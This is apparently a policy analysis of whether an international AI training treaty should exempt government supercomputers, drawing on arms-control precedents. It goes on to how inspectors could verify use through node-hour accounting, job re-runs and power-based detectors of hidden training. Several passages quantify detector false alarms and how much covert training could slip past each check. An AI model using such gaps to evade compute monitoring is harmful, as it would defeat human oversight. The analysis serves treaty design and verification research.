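Governments increasingly want their laboratories to do AI work. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. According to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform*, the Energy Department will link the supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the collaborators. The programme covers energy, basic science and national security. The department intends to develop AI for its security missions and use it in work on the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile.

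The plan builds on a laboratory network that the department first proposed in 2020 and the Biden administration continued, so a future president may well keep it too. It also removes much of the institutional separation between the laboratories and AI companies, because a company's model could run on a government machine, with government data, for a scientific purpose.

The new hardware fits this mission. The Genesis programme and AMD already share time on Lux, and Discovery, Oak Ridge's planned successor to Frontier, is due to use MI430X chips for both simulation and AI. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also plans to serve both purposes with Doudna, a machine based on NVIDIA's Rubin generation.

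In October 2025, the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system at Argonne with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, along with a smaller system, Equinox, with 10,000. At the B200's FP16 speed, Solstice would have the capacity of about 227,000 H100s, five times that of El Capitan, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at 35% of peak. Large computing projects often change before they open, but if Argonne and its partners build Solstice as announced, it will exceed the 2023 order's threshold for clusters.

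The European Union also uses its public supercomputers for AI development through its AI Factories, centres attached to EuroHPC machines that give start-ups, other companies and researchers computing time and technical help. JUPITER and LUMI each host one. The EU has also planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be similar in size to commercial data centres.

Japan has operated public machines for AI research for several years. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) trained all its language models on ABCI 3.0, a national system with NVIDIA H200s, and used TSUBAME 4.0 at the Institute of Science Tokyo for further experiments. Chinese publications also describe AI work on scientific machines, such as training models of atomic forces on LineShine and CNIS. They contain little information about how the centres divide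 computing time, so it is hard to judge whether China has anything as large as the Genesis Mission.

### Surrogate models

Even without new programmes, simulations increasingly use AI in the form of surrogate models, which are neural networks that replace part of a physical calculation. A climate code, for instance, must repeatedly calculate how radiation passes through each column of air. Researchers can run the detailed calculation many times and train a network to predict its outputs from its inputs. The code then uses the network for radiation at every step and still calculates the winds in the usual way.

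Dongarra reports a 62% saving for a climate model on LineShine, which would allow about 2.6 times as much simulation in the same machine time. But a surrogate may be wrong in conditions that its training examples didn't include, and researchers have to keep the detailed code to check it and to produce new examples.

BEAST goes further and replaces the whole forecasting code. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 12 and 24 hours ahead from two successive earlier states, without solving equations of motion. Kieckhefen and colleagues trained it on 40 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a conventional simulation. They report that its forecasts are competitive with those of the leading numerical system and that it generates large sets of alternative forecasts three to four times faster than the best existing AI model. ORBIT is more general. Its developers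 call it a foundation model, which researchers can train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, as companies do with language models.

This sequence has no obvious point where science stops and AI begins. An owner could honestly call all of it climate research, even if inspectors could call much of it AI training with equal honesty. The number of operations is a clearer measure of scale, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. BEAST used seven times as many FLOP as the draft's monitoring threshold, but a model that predicts wind and temperature is not a step towards the superintelligence the draft is meant to prevent. Mula-7B-A1B used a third as many FLOP as BEAST and can handle general text.

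The draft's FLOP thresholds apply to training, so a simulation that only runs an already trained surrogate network wouldn't count towards them. This distinction is easy to apply if researchers train the network in one job and use it in another. But some codes could retrain the network during the simulation, using results from the detailed calculation as they arrive. Inspectors would then need to separate the training arithmetic from the rest of the job.

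### How much capacity the machines add

Today's US scientific machines add little to the country's capacity for training frontier models. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together have at least 70,000 H100-equivalents. That is under 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest commercial site and about 0.4% of the total for known large AI data centres. A training run that takes 30 days at that commercial site would take about two years on El Capitan at the same efficiency. Pooling the three machines would provide less usable capacity than their total, because they are in different states and use three different kinds of chips.

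The four European machines that Raffi and colleagues compare, Alps, JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI, have a combined peak of 42.8 exaflop/s in a 16-bit format. This is about 43,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than El Capitan alone. No European government could catch up with the leading American companies by taking over its research machines. But in a country without large commercial clusters, such as Switzerland, these machines may be the main domestic means of training a big model. Coles and colleagues present the Swiss model Apertus partly as an answer to governments' wish for AI that they control.

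The comparison with commercial clusters also assumes that those clusters can train without limits. If an agreement capped their training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a state with an unmonitored El Capitan could exceed that cap every day or two. This undercuts any argument for exempting scientific machines because of their small share of world capacity. The state would still need training data and people who know how to build such models, but the Genesis Mission is bringing AI companies' expertise to the laboratories that run the machines.

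## Exempting machines by owner or purpose

Governments will probably still ask to exempt their research machines. How much an exemption would weaken an agreement depends on who grants it and what the owner must show to keep it.

### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | What the owner declares | How the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption for government or research machines | Each state, by classifying the owner or mission | Nothing, or only the category | The machine changes hands or mission, or the parties amend the agreement |
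| List of named facilities | All parties together, in an annex | Location, chips and network at the time of listing | The owner replaces or extends the machine |
| Exemption conditional on declaration and a ceiling on AI use | The agreement's technical body, which checks the conditions | The machine, plus a yearly account of AI training | The owner exceeds the ceiling or fails to report |
| Licence for a single project | The technical body, before the job starts | Code, data and planned FLOP | The job finishes or the technical body stops it |

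A blanket exemption is the easiest kind to write but also the easiest to abuse, because each state would decide which of its machines qualified and the other parties would have nothing to check. Ownership also does not reliably show how a machine is used. An exemption for government machines would not cover HPC7, a simulation machine, because the energy company Eni owns it. It would cover Lux, although AMD gets half of the machine's time, and it would cover Solstice, the huge AI system planned for Argonne, if the government owned it. Exempting "research" machines would be no better, since AI companies also do research.

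A list of named facilities avoids arguments about categories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that it named the warships each power had to scrap, and that the parties exchanged inventories and notified each other when they replaced a ship. Each government could therefore see, before it signed, what its rivals would keep. A supercomputer needs a tighter description than a battleship, because a computing centre keeps its name when its hardware is replaced. Oak Ridge has run Titan, Summit and Frontier in turn and is planning Discovery. An exemption for the facility would pass to each new machine, so the list would have to specify the chips.

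A conditional exemption gives the other parties something to verify, but the ceiling on AI training is hard to set. A ceiling based on a share of machine time would allow far too much training on large machines. At 20% of peak, El Capitan could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so 1% of its time would allow almost three times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run. An absolute ceiling works better. If the parties allowed each machine 10^23 FLOP of AI training a year, researchers could train a weather model like BEAST once. The ceiling would have to apply to the yearly total, or an owner could divide a big run into several small ones.

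However, El Capitan could use up this allowance in a little over three hours. To detect a few extra hours of training in a year, inspectors would need much the same continuous monitoring as under full coverage. The owner would escape some duties but would still have to accept this monitoring, which is the duty laboratories are most likely to resist.

A project licence relaxes the rules for one activity, such as training a climate model, but the machine stays covered. The permission ends when that work does, so the laboratory can't transfer it to another project. The drawback is paperwork and delay for every project large enough to need a licence.

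### The case for exempting laboratories

Supporters of an exemption can point out that these machines are used to forecast the weather, project the climate and help design materials, and that much of this work benefits people outside the country that pays for it. Continuous monitoring would add cost and interrupt users whose work doesn't involve AI. The largest machines are also few in number and small compared with the biggest commercial AI sites, and much of the published AI work on them consists of short speed tests. An inspectorate with limited staff would arguably do more good at commercial sites than at a supercomputer that mostly runs simulations of physical processes such as turbulence.

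Nuclear weapons laboratories have a further argument. The United States carried out over a thousand nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary moratorium, which later presidents kept in place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions permanently, but it is not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

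The plutonium, explosives and plastics in nuclear warheads deteriorate over decades, and engineers replace old parts with new ones that have never been tested in a nuclear explosion. The United States therefore relies on stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses surveillance, experiments and simulation in place of explosive tests. Scientists take sample warheads apart, X-ray imploding mock-ups and compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They check computer models of complete weapons against these results and records of past nuclear tests. Every year the directors of the weapons laboratories report whether the stockpile is still safe and reliable and whether they need a nuclear test to be sure.

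El Capitan was built for the most demanding of these simulations. If an agreement stopped them, the directors might lose confidence in some warheads, and advocates of explosive testing would have a stronger case. The moratorium is already under some political strain. President Trump called for a return to testing in October 2025, though his energy secretary said this would not involve nuclear explosions. If the United States resumed explosive tests, Russia and China would probably follow. An exemption for El Capitan could therefore be defended as a way to keep the AI agreement from undermining the testing moratorium.

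### Where the case is weak

Coverage normally wouldn't stop the simulations, although the stewardship argument assumes it would. Under the notes to the treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, owners of large data centres keep their chips and may continue non-AI work under monitoring. The danger for a weapons laboratory comes from Article VII of the MIRI draft, which requires owners to power off their chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about how they are used. A laboratory that refused close inspection could therefore lose the use of its main computer. The parties could address this without exempting the machine, for example by guaranteeing that stewardship simulations continue while they settle a dispute over verification.

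Under an agreement, laboratories could even continue some weapons simulation on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s have a theoretical FP64 peak of just over one petaflop/s. That is about what Roadrunner, a machine for weapons work at Los Alamos, achieved on Linpack in 2008, when it was the fastest supercomputer in the world. Sixteen H100s would be a poor substitute for El Capitan, because laboratories now run much more detailed models.

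The scientific benefits are also a reason to let the work continue, and it can continue on a covered machine. Small centres may have a stronger claim to relief than national laboratories. According to the notes, owners of smaller groups of chips may have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, whereas a national laboratory could keep its machine where it is. But political pressure for exemptions will come mostly from the national laboratories.

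The number of machines that would need an exemption depends on the threshold. At the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, hundreds of institutions could apply, and a treaty body that had exempted El Capitan would find it awkward to refuse a university with 64 chips.

Past use is also weak evidence. Operators can switch a scientific machine to AI work within days, the newest laboratory systems are meant for AI from the start, and El Capitan's work is classified.

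The most serious objection to a blanket exemption is that a government certifying its own supercomputer as scientific would be judging its own compliance, with no outside review. It would lack even the imperfect independence it has when supervising a private company, and it is also the party with the most to gain from a secret training run.

Rivals would then demand equal treatment and disagree about what is equal. If the United States exempted El Capitan, China could ask for the same for LineShine. The two machines are close in FP64, but El Capitan has much more AI capacity, so China might want to exempt several machines in exchange for one, or a system full of AI accelerators. It could also nominate machines it has never entered in the TOP500. An exemption for stewardship alone would benefit only nuclear-armed states. States with no warheads to maintain, such as Germany, Japan and Switzerland,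 would have good reason to demand a scientific exemption in return.

### Exclusions in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons negotiators had a similar problem, since the same substances and equipment can be used in both industry and war. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless the holder intends them for "purposes not prohibited". These purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. The types and quantities of the chemicals must also be consistent with the intended purpose.

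For the most dangerous substances, which are in its Schedule 1, the convention sets fixed limits:

- A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It may make them at one small facility, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres altogether, not counting the smallest vessels.
- One further site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and other approved sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine.
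- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine have no duty to declare it.

The operator of the small facility reports each year what it made and what it plans to make, gives 180 days' notice of changes, and accepts inspectors and monitoring instruments. This is probably the best model for a conditional exemption. But the arrangement limits equipment as well as output, which slows any attempt to build a stockpile. A ceiling on AI use would lack that safeguard, because an owner could exceed it without adding chips.

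The convention also exempts a plant from being counted as a weapons production facility if it makes a forbidden chemical only as an unavoidable by-product of legitimate work, provided that the chemical is at most 3% of its output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. A laboratory might describe the neural networks in its climate code as by-products too, but researchers choose to train them, and 3% of El Capitan's yearly capacity, at 20% of peak, is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

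The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts some plants from routine declarations entirely. States must list sites that made over 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year, even if those chemicals are in none of the convention's schedules. The limit is 30 tonnes for some chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. States don't list sites that made only hydrocarbons or explosives. India's National Authority for the convention gives the same two exclusions in its guidance, along with some simple carbon compounds. The rule is in an annex, but the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annexes bind states as firmly as the articles do.

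The UK government (2016) tells industry that the plants on the list matter because of their "versatile production capabilities". Refineries and explosives works were presumably exempted because their equipment is specialised and rebuilding it to make nerve agents would be slow and conspicuous. Supercomputers, by contrast, are designed to be versatile. Many also wouldn't qualify for an exemption limited to machines that only run simulations, since researchers have trained neural networks on Frontier, Aurora, Alps, JUPITER and LineShine.

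An excluded refinery also remains open to challenge inspections, which any party can request at "any facility or location" in another party's territory. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft adopts challenge inspections but requires consensus in its own council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own exempted machine. Negotiators would have to remove that veto before an exemption could rely on challenge inspections.

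The convention sets stricter rules for plants that once made weapons. If a state converts one to peaceful use, inspectors have unimpeded access for ten years, and the state reports annually on what the plant does. An agreement could apply the same rule to AI clusters that their owners convert to scientific use. Laboratories usually replace a supercomputer in less than ten years, though, so the access and reporting requirements would last until the machine was retired.

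### National security and research exclusions

The US Additional Protocol contains an exemption closer to what a weapons laboratory would want. The protocol is an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 2009, that gives the agency more information about American nuclear activities and access to more places. It does not apply where it would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to related locations and information. The United States decides for itself when this exemption applies.

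Other countries could accept such a broad exclusion because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so IAEA inspectors do not go there to look for a secret bomb programme. American participation mainly shows other countries that the US civil nuclear industry accepts some of the same burdens as theirs. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion in their protocols, because inspectors there are looking for hidden military sites.

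An AI agreement with one training limit for everyone would put the United States in the position of those states. A security exclusion that each country applied at its own discretion could then hide the training that the agreement forbids. Such an exclusion would make sense only in an agreement that openly allowed a few governments to keep training large models, which would be very different from the MIRI draft.

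The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions based on purpose. It doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. It also doesn't apply to systems and models created and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Either exclusion ends when the purpose changes. If a defence ministry gave a military system to the police, for example, the Act would apply to that use.

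These exclusions are tolerable because the Act is mainly a product law, protecting people from AI that companies sell or organisations put to use, and a model that stays inside a laboratory reaches few people. National security also remains the responsibility of member states under the EU's founding treaties. The MIRI draft is meant to stop certain models from being created at all, so the risk begins with training, before any sale or release. A research exclusion like the EU's would exempt training, the stage that matters most.

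Negotiators sometimes exclude an activity because they can't verify it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for almost three decades. If an AI agreement exempted classified computers because inspectors couldn't see inside them, states that wanted to continue large training runs could do so on those computers.

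### The MIRI draft's carve-outs

An agreement with high thresholds might not need to mention research institutions. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold based on training compute can single out potentially dangerous models without burdening academic institutions, because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware. They see the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Their argument holds at 10^26 FLOP, which no model known to have been trained on a scientific machine has approached, but not at the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which several research institutes have already exceeded.

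Scher and colleagues make exceptions only for kinds of training, not for machines. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above the prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft separately permits and encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery.

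Research on BEAST, for example, would be allowed because weather forecasting is a specific application. The training run would still need approval, but a carve-out for weather models could make approval almost automatic. A training run of the same length for the larger version tested on JUPITER would need a carve-out for runs above the prohibition line. The United States and China could each veto that carve-out, so a German weather model might need the consent of both governments.

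General language models would be much harder to exempt. Apertus exceeded the prohibition threshold and has no single application. Its developers also could not easily have continued training it after such an agreement took effect, because the draft sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models, and the additional training for Apertus 1.5 used about eleven times that. The draft could even restrict some computer science at the laboratories. It covers research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, which could include a team's work on more efficient training software on Frontier, even though the team used a scientific machine and worked for a scientific institution.

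The draft offers lighter verification methods for sensitive sites, adjusted to how important a site is for national security and how likely its owner is to use the chips for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may see different rules for different sites as unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement. The second criterion would also favour weapons laboratories less as they do more AI work.

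Lighter methods would not solve the licensing problem for classified AI. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the owner must report all training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must give written approval at the training facility. The inspectors may not take any data away, but the technical body's staff must have supervised access to all of it. The data for a surrogate model in a weapons code could include warhead simulations, and Livermore seems very unlikely to allow that access.

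The laboratory could avoid the procedure by keeping each surrogate model small. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and many models that replace one part of a physical calculation would need far less compute than that. The inspectors would still have to confirm that each run was below the limit, on a machine whose other work they were not allowed to see.

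## Covering the machines and verifying what they run

If negotiators refuse exemptions, inspectors have to find out what each covered machine does all year. Frontier, the open-science machine at Oak Ridge, is a good example because researchers have published a lot about how it runs. Suppose an agreement like the MIRI draft covered it and prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared work is what the operator says it is and ruling out large undeclared work. The second task is harder on a machine that hundreds of programs share.

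### Registration and declarations

At the start of the year, inspectors count Frontier's 9,408 nodes and 37,632 GPU cards on site, check the totals against the register, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed. From the count, they can calculate the most computation Frontier could perform in a year, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP at its dense FP16 peak, but they cannot determine what the chips are doing.

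Each research project then declares its programs and its expected node-hours. Laboratories already collect much of this information. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) notes that applicants for time on open American machines have to list the programs they expect to use. For AI training, an agreement would also require the model's size, the amount of training data and the planned FLOP, including for surrogate models inside a simulation. Declarations don't prove what a project runs, and people do break them. In 2014, researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a machine that belonged to the US National Science Foundation. More often, a declaration will be wrong because scientists write it months ahead and then change their methods.

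### Accounting for the node-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Frontier's nodes supply 82.4 million node-hours a year. At 35% of peak, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take all of Frontier 54 hours, or about 510,000 node-hours, which is 0.6% of the year's total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.4% of the node-hours. If maintenance, idle nodes and crashed jobs left 5% unexplained, that would be enough for eight such runs.

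The draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is worse, because inspectors would be looking for a run the size of an ordinary job. Such a run needs only about 5,100 node-hours, and most jobs on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, used between 1,000 and 10,000, according to *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022).

If the logs are genuine, the scheduler's records show which account held which nodes and when, but they show much less about what ran there. Copos and Peisert point out that a job log often gives the program's name only as "a.out", the compiler's default. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at some German centres calculate a "footprint" for each job, such as the average and maximum of several hardware-usage measurements, and try to recognise the application from it. Many of the centres still look for faulty jobs by hand.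 Footprints would also help inspectors, but they come from software that the operator controls.

On Summit, 29 people, about 1.4% of users, submitted over half of the jobs, and those jobs took more than 82% of the node-hours. Inspectors who knew a few dozen users' programs well would therefore understand most of what the machine runs. They would still need to check the other users, because 18% of a year's computing on Frontier is about 15 million node-hours, enough for 29 runs at the prohibition threshold.

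### Re-running a sample

A stronger check is to rerun part of a declared job. For a simulation, inspectors could start from one saved state, run the declared code, and compare the result with the next saved state. An exact match is unlikely because parallel programs often add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a weather model, these tiny differences grow quickly. The comparison would have to cover a short stretch of the run or use statistics instead of exact values.

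A successful re-run shows that the declared code and inputs produce the declared output, and roughly how long the job takes. If a job held its nodes for ten hours and the re-run suggests it needed only about six, the operator has to explain the other four.

Choosing which jobs to check is fairly simple mathematics. If falsely declared jobs take up a share s of the node-hours, and inspectors make n random draws in which a job's chance is proportional to its node-hours, then

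probability of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n

For one hidden run of 10^24 FLOP on Frontier, s is 0.6%, and 500 draws would have about a 95% chance of hitting it. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the chance would be only 3%, which makes the sample nearly useless. If every job were equally likely to be drawn, and the larger run consisted of about 100 jobs out of 100,000, as the segments of the Apertus run would suggest, 500 draws would hit one of them only 40% of the time. Re-running ten minutes of each sampled job on 1,000 nodes would take 83,000 node-hours, or 0.1% of Frontier's yearly total.

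These figures assume that every re-run exposes a false declaration, and that inspectors have somewhere to run them. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the workloads, which they call "a tall order". This is even harder for exascale jobs, because a job that fills 9,000 nodes doesn't fit on a small trusted cluster. Inspectors could ask for a smaller version of the problem, which would test the code without reproducing the job, or they could supervise a re-run on Frontier itself. Either way, they would need the code and inputs, which some sites have to keep secret.

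### What power and network meters add

Inspectors can use their own power meters, but they have to trust the operator's logs. Frontier's staff already record the power use of every GPU every 15 seconds and match it to the scheduler's records. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) uses these data to sort GPU activity into broad groups, but reports that power values alone cannot distinguish all the operations.

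Energy might still limit how much computing took place, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from measurements on NVIDIA A100s that a perfect power meter would fail to exclude undeclared work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because the undeclared work might use a faster number format.) The bound is so loose because the energy used per operation varies. In FP16 it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely depending on the values the chip multiplied, and across all formats it varied 25-fold.

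Extra information tightens the bound a great deal, to 0.059 under the most favourable set of conditions, which includes re-running declared work. If that margin also applied to Frontier, it would still be enough to hide 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. The margin may well be wider for simulation. In the A100 tests, which used matrix multiplication, where the data came from made only a 4% difference to the energy per operation, but Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that spend their time waiting for memory, as many physics codes do.

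Network measurements could fill some of this gap, because training exchanges data in a regular pattern. Full coverage of Frontier would require taps on all of the roughly 37,600 links from its nodes. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to prove from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed.

### Experiments on recognising training

Several groups have asked whether a machine is training a model, which is a narrower question than how much it computed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around one GPU's power cables and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings available from NVIDIA chips themselves, including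 power, temperature and memory use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested whether a GPU was doing anything other than its declared work.

| Study | Hardware | Sample | Correct results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
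| Gargiulo and Kulp | One NVIDIA H200, external probe | 930 five-second traces; 17 language models, 25 non-AI workloads | 97% of traces in the right class | part of the 3% of errors |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA GPU types, up to eight chips per server | 1,404 runs, 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% | 3.06% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | 200 five-minute traces per class | at least 96% of training traces | set at 1% per trace |
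| Kimpson | One NVIDIA H200, external probe | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | at least 99.9% of training windows | one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The electrical current probe can distinguish training from inference because only training updates the model's parameters after each batch of examples. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less current, and the dip has a recognisable spectrum. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models that weren't in its training data, which makes the 97% figure more convincing.

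At the scale of a data centre, Kimpson and colleagues look for the cycle of a large training run, which alternates roughly once a second between computing and exchanging gradients. Their algorithm follows this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so Frontier's existing records, taken every 15 seconds, are about thirty times too sparse.

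Kimpson's false-alarm figure looks better than it is because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of declared work were idle time. The active inference raised no alarm, but it lasted less than half an hour, so the result is statistically compatible with up to about six alarms an hour. Deliberate disguise lowered detection in the other three studies, to below half in the hardest tests, but did not lower it in Kimpson's study as long as his recordings of permitted work were complete and accurate.

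### From one GPU to a shared exascale machine

None of the experiments tested what a supercomputer mostly runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads are mainly short routines, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and multiplication by a sparse matrix, each repeated in a loop. A climate code, by contrast, uses dozens of such routines in turn. Rahman and Tajdari's collection includes 65 scientific runs, under 5% of the total. High accuracy on a sample like that is weak evidence of how often a classifier would mistake a real turbulence code for training.

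The hardware also differs, since every measured chip came from NVIDIA, which made none of the main processors in Frontier, El Capitan, Aurora or LineShine. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier built on one NVIDIA data-centre chip was over 90% accurate on another, but classifiers built on consumer cards were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Inspectors would probably have to collect new examples on each type of accelerator.

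More worryingly, a simulation looks more like training as it spreads over more chips. A single GPU in a test doesn't have to exchange data with others. On a whole machine, a simulation computes, exchanges boundary values and computes again, and if the cycle takes about a second, it matches the rhythm that the data-centre detector uses to identify training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their detectors labelled each of the five as training in at least 97% of traces. A better algorithm wouldn't help, since two programs that produce the same power trace will get the same label. The 1% false-alarm rate in the table applies to a facility that mostly serves AI models, and nobody has measured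 the rate for one that mostly runs physics simulations.

Sharing a machine among jobs also weakens the signal. In the main simulations, one training run drew 90% of the AI load behind the meter. On Frontier, such a run might be one of many jobs, including permitted training runs with their own power rhythms. A single meter for the building couldn't show which job produced a given rhythm, so inspectors would need meters on rows or racks and would have to match the readings to the scheduler's records.

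Copos and Peisert tested a shared rack, but with CPUs only. In work from 2015–17 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they measured the current drawn by 36 nodes 120 times a second and trained a classifier on scientific benchmark programs, with 50 runs of each. When one program ran alone, the classifier identified six of the ten programs well, three of them perfectly. It recognised a solver called CG only 3% of the time, and it mislabelled other programs as an integer sort so often that only 17% of its integer-sort labels were right. They then added recordings together to imitate several jobs running at once. Average accuracy fell, but one heavy program remained recognisable among ten others. This is mildly encouraging for inspectors, who care most about heavy jobs.

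Progress since then has been slow partly because centres kept their data to themselves. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released labelled monitoring logs for that reason. Unfamiliar programs also remain a problem. *Minos* (2026) classifies GPU jobs by power and performance so that operators can save energy. It notes that profiles are easy to collect for well-known workloads, but that an administrator can't easily choose settings for a job that hasn't been profiled.

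Kimpson's method depends entirely on such a set, because inspectors have to record every permitted workload beforehand. When he left one declared type of inference out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. With a short reference recorded in a single session, it flagged 29% of the same workload on other days. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, since a faulty reference can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm when it should.

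For a machine with 300 codes, five typical configurations of each and three 15-minute sessions per configuration, the recordings would take about 1,100 hours. Many could run at the same time on different nodes, so the machine time needed is acceptable. But scientists change their codes all the time. Copos and Peisert cite estimates that 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the workload at many centres, so a library of recordings might cover those and leave the rest to other methods.

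### A thousand false alarms

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose Frontier ran 100,000 jobs in a year, ten of them undeclared training, and a classifier caught 97% of training jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would flag about ten genuine cases and a thousand innocent ones:

share of alarms that are genuine = (0.97 × 10) ÷ (0.97 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 1%

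That is about 19 false alarms a week. If each took an analyst one day to resolve, the work would require four to five full-time analysts. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, it would require about 14.

The data-centre detector's 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute trace. An eight-hour job contains 96 traces, so if errors were independent, 62% of innocent jobs would trigger at least one alarm. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining all the traces into one running test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Inspectors would need a similar test for jobs.

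In practice, errors on a supercomputer wouldn't be independent. A climate code whose rhythm resembles training would trigger the detector nearly every time it ran. This could push the total far above a thousand, but it would also make the alarms easier to deal with. Analysts could examine the code once, re-run a segment, record its signature and accept later jobs that matched. They could also set aside any project that used fewer than 5,000 node-hours in the year, because it couldn't have reached 10^22 FLOP at 35% of peak.

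Correct alarms would also be a problem, because much of the training on these machines would be permitted. If 5,000 of the 100,000 jobs trained small models for weather or chemistry, the classifier would correctly flag about 4,850 of them, and inspectors would learn nothing new. The instruments would be more useful for comparing each job with its declaration. Inspectors would have reason to question a declared simulation that looks like training, or a declared small training run that draws full power for a week.

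Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which opens an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. On Frontier, the inquiry could begin with the job's records and a call to the user, then move to the source code and a supervised re-run. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most technical measures, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Keeping a large project secret is fairly difficult at an open laboratory with about two thousand users and much easier at a closed weapons laboratory.

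### Safeguards on exported supercomputers

Governments have monitored the use of foreign supercomputers before. Starting in the 1980s, the United States coordinated with Japan, the other main manufacturer, to attach security conditions to supercomputer exports that a buyer might use for nuclear weapons design or code-breaking. The buyer typically had to keep usage logs, restrict who could log in, block remote access and admit the supplier's staff, who watched for unusual jobs.

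India's Cray is the best-known case. India asked for a two-processor X-MP/24, and in 1987 the United States agreed to sell it a one-processor X-MP/14 instead, for monsoon forecasting. The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi under conditions that included American staff on site and limits on who could use it and for what. Monitoring it was about as easy as monitoring gets, because the computer stood in one room, had one main task, and needed the manufacturer's engineers for maintenance anyway.

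No public evidence has emerged that India misused it. This is consistent with the safeguards having worked on that machine, but it is weak evidence because outsiders never had the logs to examine. The safeguards did less to achieve the wider aim. India started a national programme that produced the PARAM supercomputers, its main nuclear research centre built parallel machines, and in 1998 the country tested nuclear weapons.

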